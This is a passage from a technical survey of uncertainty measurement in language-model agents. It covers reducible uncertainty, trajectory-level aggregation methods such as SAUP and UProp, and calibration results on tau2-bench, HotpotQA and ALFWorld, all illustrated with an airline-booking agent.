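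Suppose a booking to the wrong Portland costs $200 to correct. If the two cities are equally likely, either booking has an expected loss of $100. A clear answer from the customer would bring this to zero, so all $100 is reducible by asking. Looking up her last trip would leave a 10% chance of error and an expected loss of $20, so $80 is reducible that way. If the airline lets her switch cities for free, the expected loss is zero before the agent asks or looks anything up, although the entropy is still 1 bit. This definition gives entropy when the "action" is to state a probability forecast and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome.

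The definition requires choosing a loss, a way of updating beliefs, and a policy for gathering data. In its full form it also assumes unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating how much uncertainty a limited amount would remove. For an agent, a limited amount might be one question and two database calls. The estimate depends on the agent's predictions of what it might observe, which may be poor. The agent also computes the expected loss from its own beliefs, so if it is certain the customer means Oregon, it has no uncertainty by this measure, even if she means Maine. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat checks against the outside world as a separate requirement. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) instead includes the comparison with the outside world in the risk, as a bias term alongside the uncertainty terms.

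Young reaches a similar position by proving that two common beliefs about epistemic uncertainty contradict each other, namely that it equals the mutual information and that more training data removes it. In an airline version of the counterexample, a developer has a million records of domestic bookings and wants to know whether customers can change the name on an international ticket. If the domestic and international rules are unrelated, another million domestic records will not help, but reading the international terms will. The mutual information is rightly above zero because there is something to learn, but more data of the same kind never reduces it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove. Whether an uncertainty is reducible then depends on which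 ways of getting data are permitted.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count any uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce as epistemic. They call the rest "effectively" aleatoric relative to the sources someone has thought to test. They acknowledge the drawback that a developer has to name the possible sources in advance. An agent that tests only for ambiguity and missing facts will classify uncertainty caused by a broken tool as aleatoric.

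Testing the sources one at a time can also mislead. The contributions of independent sources do not always add up, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write that they do. Suppose the agent doesn't know which Portland the customer visited last time, or whether she wants the same city again or the other one. If all the possibilities are equally likely, learning either fact alone leaves the destination at 50/50, while learning both settles it. Each source contributes zero bits separately, and the pair contributes one. An agent that measured them separately would conclude that it had nothing to gain from looking. Young uses the same logical structure to show that an observation can create epistemic uncertainty. In the Portland example, once the agent has looked up the customer's last trip, it can gain 1 bit by asking whether she wants the same city.

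### Incomplete requests and missing knowledge

Lin and colleagues sort agents' uncertainty into five sources. Two are the usual categories of aleatoric uncertainty, such as an underspecified request, and epistemic uncertainty, such as a missing fact. The other three are unreliable tools and environments, errors accumulated from earlier steps, and claims from other agents. The list helps identify who could address each source, although the categories overlap.

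The user is usually best placed to complete an underspecified request. The agent may also find the missing detail in her profile or earlier messages, and the company can set a default. How much of the uncertainty is reducible depends on which of these sources the agent may use. If an agent processes requests overnight, with no access to the user or her records, the ambiguity is irreducible. Even when the agent can ask, Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the user may not know the missing information. She may know that she is attending a wedding in Portland but not which state it is in, or she may not have decided when to fly home.

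If the agent lacks a fact, such as the airline's current baggage limit, the user is often the wrong person to ask. The agent can search for it or consult a larger model, and the developer can add it to the next training run. Lin and colleagues recommend retrieval or deferral (passing the decision to a human or another system). Deferral may lead to a better decision, but it doesn't reduce the agent's uncertainty unless the agent receives the answer. Some uncertainty will remain if nobody has recorded the fact, or if the agent finds the right passage but reasons badly from it, as Nan and colleagues observed with science questions.

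### Unreliable tool results

A tool can return a wrong, partial or outdated result. Lin and colleagues consider this noise aleatoric from the agent's perspective at a given step, because it comes from the observation, not the model. They add that the agent can sometimes reduce this uncertainty by repeating the query or checking another source, which makes the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty less clear.

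Separating uncertainty about a tool's next result from uncertainty about the fact the agent wants to know makes it clearer which uncertainty can be reduced. Suppose a seat is equally likely to be free or taken, and a database call returns the correct status 90% of the time. If each call errs independently, the agent can repeat the call and rely on the majority result. If the database stores its first result and returns it every time, further calls add no information. The table gives the average uncertainty about the seat, in bits, after each number of calls.

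| Calls | Independent errors | Same stored result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

Young proves that uncertainty of this kind shrinks geometrically with independent observations. With a 10% error rate, the proof implies that at most 0.6ᵏ bits remain on average after k calls. But no number of calls makes the next result fully predictable, because even an agent that knows the seat is free faces a 10% chance that the next call will return "taken", which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. More calls can therefore reduce the agent's uncertainty about the seat, but the noise in a single call is irreducible.

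If a result is stored or outdated, the agent needs a different source or a time stamp, or the operator has to repair the database. Even a correct result leaves some uncertainty, because someone else may buy the seat before the agent does.

An agent also needs to know how reliable its tools and users are, and its own token probabilities are a poor guide. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks in which a second language model plays the user. The probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the user's messages differed greatly from those of the model that wrote them. Oh and colleagues suggest that an additional model, trained or prompted to predict the environment, might do better. Their formulation does not cover unreliable or deliberately deceptive tools and users, and they say that an agent facing these may need to estimate explicitly how far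 to trust each piece of evidence.

### Errors and claims passed along

If the customer writes "next Friday" and the agent enters the wrong week, every later search can work perfectly and return real flights for the wrong date. Lin and colleagues call this accumulated uncertainty. It usually begins as one of the other kinds, in this case an ambiguous phrase, so counting it separately would count the same doubt twice. It still needs separate attention because the later steps can look certain.

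The agent could discover the mistake by rereading the original message, and a separate checker could compare the booking with the request. The customer could also catch it if the agent shows her the full date before payment. If the agent keeps only a summary that contains the wrong date, rereading it won't reveal the mistake. Lin and colleagues recommend replanning, rollback or early intervention, but someone has to suspect the error before the agent can undo it. After the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket, a check can still remove the uncertainty about the date but can no longer prevent the loss, so little reducible uncertainty remains by the decision-based definition.

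Claims from other agents create a similar problem. One agent may tell another that a hotel is next to the airport without mentioning that it guessed. The second agent then lacks the information it needs to judge how uncertain the claim is. Agreement among several agents can make this worse when their errors are not independent. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and err independently on a yes-or-no question that starts at 50/50, a unanimous answer is 99.9% likely to be right. If all three copied the same web page, their answer is only 90% likely to be right. Lin and colleagues warn that agents with shared training histories may agree because they make the same errors.

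The agent that made the claim can reduce this uncertainty by passing on its evidence, and the receiving agent can do so by checking an independent source. A coordinator can give less weight to claims with a common origin and keep a record of dissenting answers. Errors that all the available models share will remain until someone consults a source outside the group. Lin and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Papamarkou and colleagues that every component of an agent should pass on a probability distribution and the system would combine these distributions consistently, but none of the agent systems in their survey does this.

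### When several actions are equally good

An agent can be uncertain which action it will take even when the choice doesn't matter. Suppose flights at 9:10 and 9:20 have the same price and duration, and the customer has no preference. An agent that picks each half the time has 1 bit of entropy over its actions. An agent evenly split between booking a flight to Portland, Oregon and one to Portland, Maine also has 1 bit, but it could send the customer to the wrong city.

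Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem for agents. Nobody can fully specify a complex task in advance, so many steps have several valid actions, and a high uncertainty score could mean either that several actions are valid or that the agent doesn't know the right one. The two examples have the same action probabilities, so any score computed only from those probabilities must also be the same. Sampling the agent repeatedly has the same limitation, since it only estimates those probabilities. Verbalized confidence could distinguish the examples in principle, but agents are usually asked how likely an action is to be the right one, which presupposes that there is only one.

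Grouping actions by meaning doesn't solve the problem, because "book the 9:10" and "book the 9:20" mean different things even though they are equally good. Lin and colleagues explain that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task as well as on their meaning. Mutual information can also be misleading. If the agent asks which flight the customer wants and she picks one at random, her answer determines the booking and removes the full bit of uncertainty. The uncertainty is therefore reducible, even though reducing it doesn't lead to a better booking.

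The type of action also affects the score. *DualSpec* (2026), a study of web research agents, reports lower average token probabilities when the agent writes a search query than when it opens a page. Letting the model reason first raised both, but raised those for searches more. A guardrail with one threshold for all actions could therefore stop searches more often than page visits, even if searches were no riskier.

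Research on robots shows more directly how valid alternatives affect measured uncertainty. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) includes a task in which a robot must put two coffee pots on a stove and can start with either. Entropy across sampled plans was much higher than on comparable tasks, but a score that measured uncertainty only around the chosen plan was modestly higher. Using the second score to decide when to replan cut the number of decisions by 14.7%, and the success rate stayed at 75%. A similar score for a booking agent would not count harmless variety as uncertainty, but it might also miss a serious mistake, because every step of the plan may look certain once the agent has settled on Oregon.

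A more direct approach is to try the alternatives and compare the results. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) does this for video games. It copies a game state, applies each of the 15 available actions to a copy, and compares the resulting images and rewards. It then merges actions with identical results before computing entropy. An airline agent can't return to the state before a purchase to try another ticket, though a developer could run such tests in a simulated booking system. Even there, the test would keep the 9:10 and 9:20 flights separate, because their results differ even though they are equally good.

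Recognizing equally good actions requires a measure of how good their results are. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separately estimates the entropy of an agent's beliefs about its situation and how much knowing the true situation would improve its choice of action. For the two flights, the improvement would be zero however high the entropy was. Calculating this improvement requires a value for the state that each action leads to, which action probabilities alone do not provide.

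## Adding up uncertainty over many steps, and how well the total predicts failure

An agent may take fifty steps to finish one task, so a guardrail needs a way to combine their uncertainties. Some methods measure how predictable the whole trajectory was, and others estimate the chance that the task will succeed. A predictable trajectory can still end in failure, and neither approach has worked consistently across models and tasks in the published tests.

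### The probability of a whole trajectory

In the formulation of Oh and colleagues, actions (A) and observations (O) are random draws, while the state (E) follows from them by a fixed rule. The probability of a trajectory with T turns is therefore a product:

P(trajectory) = P(E₀, O₀) × Π P(Aₜ | Eₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁) P(Oₜ | Aₜ, Eₜ), multiplied over t = 1 to T

E₀ is the task specification and O₀ is the customer's opening message. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which Oh and colleagues use as the total uncertainty:

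U(trajectory) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ [U(Aₜ | Eₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁) + U(Oₜ | Aₜ, Eₜ)], summed over t = 1 to T

The opening request contributes one term, and each turn adds a term for the agent's action and another for what the user or tool returns. U can be either the negative log probability of what happened or the entropy, which averages that quantity over everything that could have happened.

Suppose an agent asks a customer which Portland she means, an action it had an 80% chance of taking. She is equally likely to answer Oregon or Maine. The agent then books a flight, which it had a 95% chance of choosing given her answer. The question, answer and booking contribute 0.32, 1 and 0.07 bits, for a total of about 1.4 bits. A careless agent skips the question and books a flight to Oregon, an action it had a 90% chance of taking, so its total is only 0.15 bits. The careless agent has the lower total even though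 it sends half of its customers to the wrong city.

The total has this flaw because it measures how surprising the trajectory was, not how likely it was to fail. Oh and colleagues require a good score to be lower, on average, for successful trajectories than for failed ones, but the formula does not guarantee that the total meets this standard.

None of the terms can be negative, so the total cannot fall as a run continues. The customer's answer adds one bit even though it resolves the doubt about the city. Oh and colleagues therefore also propose a signed update, in which a useful answer can lower the total.

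### Sum, maximum, average and last step

Many existing scores include only some of the terms in the total. A single question and answer has one action and no later observation, so its total is the uncertainty of the question plus that of the answer. Most methods for language models use only the answer's uncertainty.

When a model reasons in several steps without outside input, there are no observation terms, so the total is the uncertainty of the question plus the sum of the step uncertainties. Some methods instead use only the uncertainty of the most uncertain step, and others use a weighted average across steps. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the last step gives that step's uncertainty. Oh and colleagues point out that the sum is always at least as large as the maximum, which is at least as large as any weighted average.

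These choices can change which of two runs looks riskier. Suppose one agent makes five decisions. The fourth is a guess between the two Portlands, with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the other four are routine, with 0.1 bits each. Another agent makes twenty routine decisions of 0.1 bits each. The table gives each run's score in bits. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared uncertainty, so large values affect it more than they affect an ordinary average.

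| Score | Five steps, one a guess | Twenty routine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Root mean square | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Last step | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The sum makes the routine run look riskier just because it is longer. The last-step score misses the guess because the agent had already settled on a city by the time it booked. The average reflects the guess, but later steps dilute it. If the first agent took fifteen more routine steps, its average would fall to about 0.15 bits, even though it would have learned nothing more about the city.

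### Giving some steps more weight

A step should get more weight if uncertainty there is more likely to spoil the result. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to identify such steps in *SAUP* (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) by measuring how far an agent has strayed from its task.

The agents in SAUP repeat a cycle of writing a thought, taking an action such as a search, and reading the result. For each cycle, SAUP computes an uncertainty Uₜ from the token probabilities of the thought and action, adjusted for their length. It then uses a small language model trained to find answers in passages to measure the distance between the original question and the agent's work so far, and the distance between the agent's action and its result.

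A hidden Markov model converts the distances into weights. This is a statistical model that infers a sequence of unobserved states from a sequence of measurements. Here the states are "correct", "moderately deviated" and "highly deviated", and people had to label example steps to train the model. With Wₜ for the weight of step t and N for the number of steps, the final score is the root mean square of the weighted uncertainties:

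U = √[(1/N) Σ (Wₜ Uₜ)²]

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the score could distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Their agents could search Wikipedia when answering questions from HotpotQA (which require combining several facts) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions with unstated reasoning steps), and Google when answering questions from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). The table gives the AUROC of the final step's uncertainty, the unweighted root mean square of the uncertainty over all steps, and SAUP.

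| Dataset and model | Final step | Unweighted, all steps | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.664 | 0.717 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.635 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.669 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 70B | 0.579 | 0.615 | 0.638 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.554 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
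| StrategyQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.557 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |

Including the earlier steps helped in every case, even without weights. The weights made a large difference on StrategyQA, which had only 229 questions, and a much smaller difference elsewhere. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, all three unweighted averages that Zhao and colleagues tried scored slightly higher than SAUP.

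The hidden Markov model seems to contribute little. Using the two distances directly as weights came within about 0.03 of the full method in every case, and did better with Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA (0.809 against 0.783). This simpler version also does not need human labels. The full method does, and Zhao and colleagues identify this as a limitation. They add that poor uncertainty estimates at individual steps would undermine any weighting. These agents only looked things up and answered questions; they had no user to consult and could not buy or delete anything.

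SAUP counts all of a step's uncertainty, including harmless variety such as an agent's indecision between two equally good flights. UProp, a method that Duan and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims to count only the uncertainty that comes from what the model doesn't know. As Lin and colleagues describe it, UProp applies mutual information to the whole sequence of decisions. Let θ stand for the unknown factors behind the model's choices, s₀ for the starting state, a₁ to a_T for the actions, and hₜ₋₁ for the history before step t. Then

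I(θ; a₁, …, a_T | s₀) = Σ I(θ; aₜ | hₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Suppose that several differently trained versions of a model are equally plausible, and that half of them take "Portland" to mean the city in Oregon and half the one in Maine. The version then determines which flights the agent searches for, so the search adds 1 bit to the mutual information. Once the agent has searched for flights to Oregon, every version consistent with that search would also book Oregon, so the choice of city at the booking step adds nothing. If every version picks between the 9:10 and 9:20 flights at random, that choice adds 1 bit to the entropy of the actions but nothing to the mutual information. The total mutual information is therefore 1 bit, all from the search step.

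The equation has terms only for actions. If θ also influenced what users and tools return, their replies would carry information about θ, and a complete equation would need terms for them. Estimation also takes a lot of computation, because UProp samples alternative paths and compares the actions they lead to. Ten samples at each of fifty steps would take 500 model runs. Lin and colleagues warn that resampling complete runs may be impossible for an agent that sends messages or deletes files, because each repetition changes the environment.

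### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated tasks

None of these scores is a probability of success. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the agent's confidence in each of its steps can give the wrong probability, even when the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated. For five steps at 90%, the product is 59%, but the agent's actual chance of success may differ.

Their example is a task with two steps, both of which depend on the same toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for each. The product is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time, because heads makes both steps succeed. If instead one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, 1/2 is still calibrated for each step and the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

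Both cases can arise in travel booking. If an agent guesses the city once, then searches for flights and books one, it will get both steps right or both wrong. The opposite happens if a travel credit can cover only one leg of a return trip and the agent applies it to a leg at random. The credit pays for each leg half the time, but never for both on the same trip.

For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

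P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. When each step succeeds 90% of the time, this comes to 0.81 + 0.09ρ. The chance is 81% if the steps are independent and 90% if they always succeed or fail together. The confidences alone don't reveal which case applies.

A product of conditional probabilities is always correct. Let λₜ be the chance that step t fails, given that every earlier step succeeded. If a single failed step ruins the task, its chance of success is

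R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T)

With a 5% chance of failure at each of 20 steps, R is 36%. λₜ is hard to estimate late in a task because few runs get that far without an error. Of 1,000 runs with this 5% failure rate, about 377 would reach the twentieth step without one.

The problem also depends on what counts as a successful step. In the coin example, a step succeeds if it achieves its own immediate goal. Lin and colleagues consider counting a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterward. Paying for the outbound flight would then be a failure if it used up the credit needed for the return. Step results defined this way always combine correctly. However, an agent or guardrail usually can't tell during the run whether the task can still succeed, and estimating that is the original problem.

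Many agents can also recover from a failed step, which the product formula ignores. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Tran-Truong and Le (2026) that allows for recovery by treating an agent as moving among a few states until it succeeds or fails for good. Suppose that at each step an agent that is on track has a 30% chance of finishing correctly, a 60% chance of staying on track and a 10% chance of going off track. An agent that is off track has a 20% chance of getting back, a 70% chance of staying off track and a 10% chance of failing for good. If r is the chance of eventual success from on track and s the chance from off track, then

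r = 0.3 + 0.6r + 0.1s

s = 0.2r + 0.7s

The solution is r = 0.9 and s = 0.6, so an agent that has made a mistake still succeeds more often than not. The calculation's accuracy depends on the choice of states and the estimated chances of moving between them.

Overconfidence at each step can make the product of confidences too high, by an amount that grows with every multiplication, while steps that tend to succeed or fail together can make it too low. Lin and colleagues measured both effects on chains of four independent questions, with 150 chains in each of four conditions. The questions were school mathematics problems and trivia, and the model answered the questions in each chain either in one shared conversation or in separate ones. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors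 were measurably correlated, overconfidence accounted for an error of 0.468 and dependence between questions for only 0.048.

Dependence mattered more when each step built on the last. ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent does chores by moving around and handling objects. It includes a planning program that can calculate how many steps remain, so Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not increase that number. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them without an error, but the actual figure was 62%. For 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

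### A pilot on customer service tasks

Oh and colleagues tested simple scores on τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark with a simulated user. They used all 114 tasks in the retail domain, where customers want to change orders or return goods, and all 114 in the telecom domain, where the agent helps fix problems with phones and mobile data. They tested two models as the agent, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, a large open-source model. Kimi-K2.5 always simulated the user. Each agent attempted each task once, although four attempts are standard for this benchmark.

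The test compared three scores. Two came from the agent's token probabilities: the average negative log probability of the tokens it wrote, and the average entropy over the five most likely candidates for each token. For the third, verbalized confidence, the researchers asked the agent at each turn for the probability that its current response or action was correct, and averaged the answers. The table gives each score's AUROC for distinguishing failed runs from successful ones. The failure counts are calculated from the reported success rates.

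| Agent and domain | Success rate | Failures | Negative log probability | Entropy | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 56 | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 55 | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 63 | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 4 | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

With 114 runs and roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, a score with no predictive value would have an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95 of 100 experiments. Only the three scores for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks are above that range, two of them only narrowly. That combination of model and tasks is also the only one that stands out in Oh and colleagues' own tests of rank correlation.

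The figures for Kimi-K2.5 on telecom tasks look similar but provide almost no evidence, because the agent failed only four times. Moving one of those four runs from the riskiest position to the safest would lower the AUROC by 0.25. A score unrelated to failure could easily have an AUROC anywhere between 0.21 and 0.79.

A guardrail would need the score during the run as well as at the end. Oh and colleagues therefore plotted average uncertainty over the course of successful and failed runs, and found that the curves did not separate the two groups at any stage. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply toward the end in the failed runs, so a guardrail that treated falling uncertainty as a good sign would have rated those runs as safer than the successful ones.

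The pilot tests averaged action uncertainty. It omits the terms for the opening request and for what users and tools return, so it does not show how well the full total would predict failure.

The user's term is hard to estimate because the agent's model estimates poorly how probable the user's messages were. Oh and colleagues showed this by averaging its estimates over each run and comparing the distribution of these averages with that from the model that wrote the messages. In many cases, an additional model came closer when prompted to act as an impartial observer and predict the next message or tool result.

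Matching the distribution is a weak test, though, because two estimates can have the same distribution over a hundred runs and still disagree about which runs were uncertain. Real customers would be harder to predict than a simulated user, because people write differently from language models.

Better scores would also require better data. τ²-bench records whether each task succeeded but does not mark which turns were right or wrong. In a survey of 44 agent benchmarks released between February 2023 and February 2026, Oh and colleagues found only four that evaluate every turn: API-Bank, Mind2Web, Clembench and Agent-as-a-Judge. Another ten check intermediate milestones, and the remaining 30 evaluate only the complete run. Labeling turns is slow because a run can exceed a hundred steps, and a person may need hours to learn the rules an agent is supposed to follow.

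### Checking forecasts during the run

Lin and colleagues avoid the need for turn-level labels by asking the agent, at each step, for the probability that the whole task will succeed. They then compare these forecasts with the final result, which most benchmarks already record. They call each point where they collect a forecast a "checkpoint".

Their measure is the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. It sorts the forecasts from all checkpoints into ten ranges, such as 60% to 70%. For each range, it takes the gap between the average forecast and the share of those forecasts that came from successful runs. The TC-ECE is the average of these gaps, with more weight for ranges that contain more forecasts. A value of zero means the average forecast matches the share from successful runs in every range.

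Errors at different stages of a run can cancel out in the TC-ECE. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 70% chance of success. 90% of its early forecasts come from runs that succeed, but only 50% of its late forecasts do. If there are as many early forecasts as late ones, the overall success rate is 70% and the TC-ECE is zero, although the agent is underconfident by 20 percentage points early and overconfident by 20 points late. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each stage, which is the average forecast minus the success rate and is positive when the agent is overconfident.

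In two of the four experiments, an agent answered 300 HotpotQA questions with at most six steps per question. In the other two, an agent had up to 50 steps to complete chores in ALFWorld, and tried each of 134 games several times. The early and late columns give the signed gaps, which for ALFWorld cover the first ten and last ten steps.

| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
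|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 65.7% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 71.7% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51.4% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 31.7% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were overconfident late in the run, and more so than at the start, when only the two Qwen models were underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was less well calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248 against 0.125. Gemini's late overconfidence is estimated from only 13 checkpoints, so its exact size is uncertain, and the researchers did not test Gemini on the longer task.

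This is partly because the runs still in progress at a late step are mostly the difficult ones. An agent that is still searching for an object at step 45 of 50 will probably fail, so a calibrated forecast of its success would be low. Llama's average forecast rose instead. Its success rate and early gap imply an average forecast of about 60% during the first ten steps. In the last ten, a gap of 0.832 means the average forecast was at least 83%, although very few of the remaining runs succeeded.

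In both ALFWorld experiments, by contrast, the agents were underconfident about whether their current action was correct, and this worsened toward the end. Late in a run, the same agent could therefore have too little confidence in its current action and far too much in its success at the task. A developer who has checked the accuracy of one confidence estimate can't assume that the other is equally accurate.

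### Comparing forecasts with the step number

The step number alone is somewhat predictive of the result, so Lin and colleagues built a baseline that predicts success only from how many steps the agent has taken. The table compares this baseline with the agent's own forecast and with the running product of its step confidences. The AUROC figures combine checkpoints from all stages of the runs.

| Model and task | TC-ECE, forecast | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, forecast | AUROC, product | AUROC, step number |
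|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number beat the agents' forecasts on both measures. Successful runs tend to finish early, while failing runs continue until the step limit. For Qwen3.5-9B, the easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

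The comparison came out differently on HotpotQA. Qwen2.5-32B's forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's runs were so short and so similar in length that the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Its forecast and its product of step confidences both ranked runs better than the step number did, and these differences remained significant after the correction. Whether an agent's stated confidence adds anything to a step counter therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

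These AUROC figures include comparisons between early and late checkpoints, so they only partly measure how well a guardrail could choose which of several runs to stop at step 20. The step-number baseline does well in the table because of those comparisons. Among runs at step 20, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because the step number is the same for all of them. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 could likewise come largely from its rising confidence in runs that were going badly, so it doesn't show that, among runs at the same step, the ones with higher forecasts failed more often.

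Evaluators can also overstate how well a baseline would work in a guardrail by giving it information that is available only after a run ends, such as the run's final length. When Lin and colleagues gave the HotpotQA baseline this length, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. The curves that Oh and colleagues plotted for τ²-bench have a related limitation, since they show uncertainty against the share of the run completed, which also depends on the final length.

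Lin and colleagues recalibrated the forecasts by using past runs to map each one to the success rate actually observed, while keeping the forecasts in the same order. This reduced Qwen2.5-32B's TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the late gaps hardly changed because the same correction applied at every step. With Llama in ALFWorld, recalibration brought the TC-ECE below 0.001 by replacing nearly every forecast with the average success rate across checkpoints, which was 11%. Those forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish a failing run from a successful one.

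A map that also used the step number could correct the gaps at late steps, but it would need more data because few runs get that far. Lin and colleagues did not test SAUP, UProp or other trained methods for combining steps, and these might do better than an agent's own forecast.

The ALFWorld runs also show that a warning would have to come early. In runs where the planning program found an error, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama. At that step, Qwen's average confidence in its action was 86% and Llama's was 84%. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal again as it had been before the error. But only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps the agents used up recovering.

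## A model in which uncertainty can fall as the agent learns more

In the additive formula of Oh and colleagues, every turn increases the total uncertainty, even when the customer clears up the agent's doubt. Averaging over turns lets the score fall, but it doesn't account for what kind of action the agent took. They instead propose the conditional uncertainty reduction process, in which some actions lower the total and others raise it.

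This model was originally the main subject of their paper, which they first released in early February 2026 as *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents*. In March, after feedback from other researchers, they revised the paper to cover a wider range of problems and moved the model to an appendix, where they present it as a recommendation with one prototype implementation. Their pilot experiment did not test the model, and no one seems to have published a test of it yet.

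Oh and colleagues motivate the model with the example of a customer who hasn't fully specified her goal. After searching for flights, the agent can choose by reasoning alone or ask her. They write that agents that ask tend to do better here, while agents that reason alone are often more confident. A score based only on the agent's confidence would then wrongly favor reasoning alone.

### Which actions lower the total

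The model sorts actions by two properties. An interactive action gathers information from a user or a tool. An evidential action is factual, or at least doesn't conflict with stored data. Only actions with both properties lower the total uncertainty. The table lists the paper's five classes of action, with examples from airline bookings.

| Class of action | Example | Interactive? | Effect on the total |
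|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Search for flights, or ask for a reservation number | Yes | Lowers it, if evidential |
| Asking for clarification or confirmation | "Do you want me to book this flight?" | Yes | Lowers it, if evidential |
| Thinking | Plan the next few actions | No | Raises it |
| Changing the state with a tool | Book or cancel a flight | No | Raises it |
| Giving final information | Tell the customer that the refund is on its way | No | Raises it |

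Booking a flight uses a tool, but Oh and colleagues class it as non-interactive because it changes the airline's database. An interactive action is not always evidential. For example, looking up a reservation number that the agent invented raises the total uncertainty.

Oh and colleagues propose classifying actions with fixed rules, a language model acting as a judge, or both. In their sample instructions, the judge checks whether the details in a tool call came from the user or from earlier results, whether claims about policy match the policy document, and whether tool results confirm the facts the agent states. The judge can also answer "uncertain", but their uncertainty model has no separate rule for that answer.

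### The information gate

The prototype, which Oh and colleagues call information gating, multiplies the uncertainty of each action by a number g that depends on the action's class. With A for actions, O for observations and E for the state, as before, the total is

Ũ = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ U(Aₜ | Eₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁) gₜ, summed over t = 1 to T

For an action that is both interactive and evidential,

gₜ = −Info(Oₜ; O₀ | Eₜ∖O₀) / U(Aₜ | Eₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁)

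and for any other action,

gₜ = 1 + U(Oₜ | Aₜ, Eₜ) / U(Aₜ | Eₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁)

Info is the information that the new observation Oₜ gives about the customer's opening message O₀, and Eₜ∖O₀ is the record so far without that message.

The formulas simplify because multiplying g by the action uncertainty cancels the same term in g's denominator. An interactive and evidential turn contributes −Info. Any other turn contributes the uncertainty of the action plus that of the observation, as in the original formula. Computing these contributions directly is also safer in a program, since calculating g requires division by zero whenever the agent is certain of its action.

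The gate can correct the ranking of the two booking agents compared earlier. The careful agent, which asked about the city, contributed 1.39 bits over its turns, and the careless one, which didn't ask, contributed 0.15 bits. If the gate subtracts 1 bit for the customer's answer and keeps the 0.07 bits for the booking, the careful agent's score falls to −0.93 bits, below the careless agent's, which stays at 0.15 bits.

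If the classifier wrongly marked the question as non-interactive, the careful agent would go back to +1.39 bits and look riskier than the careless one.

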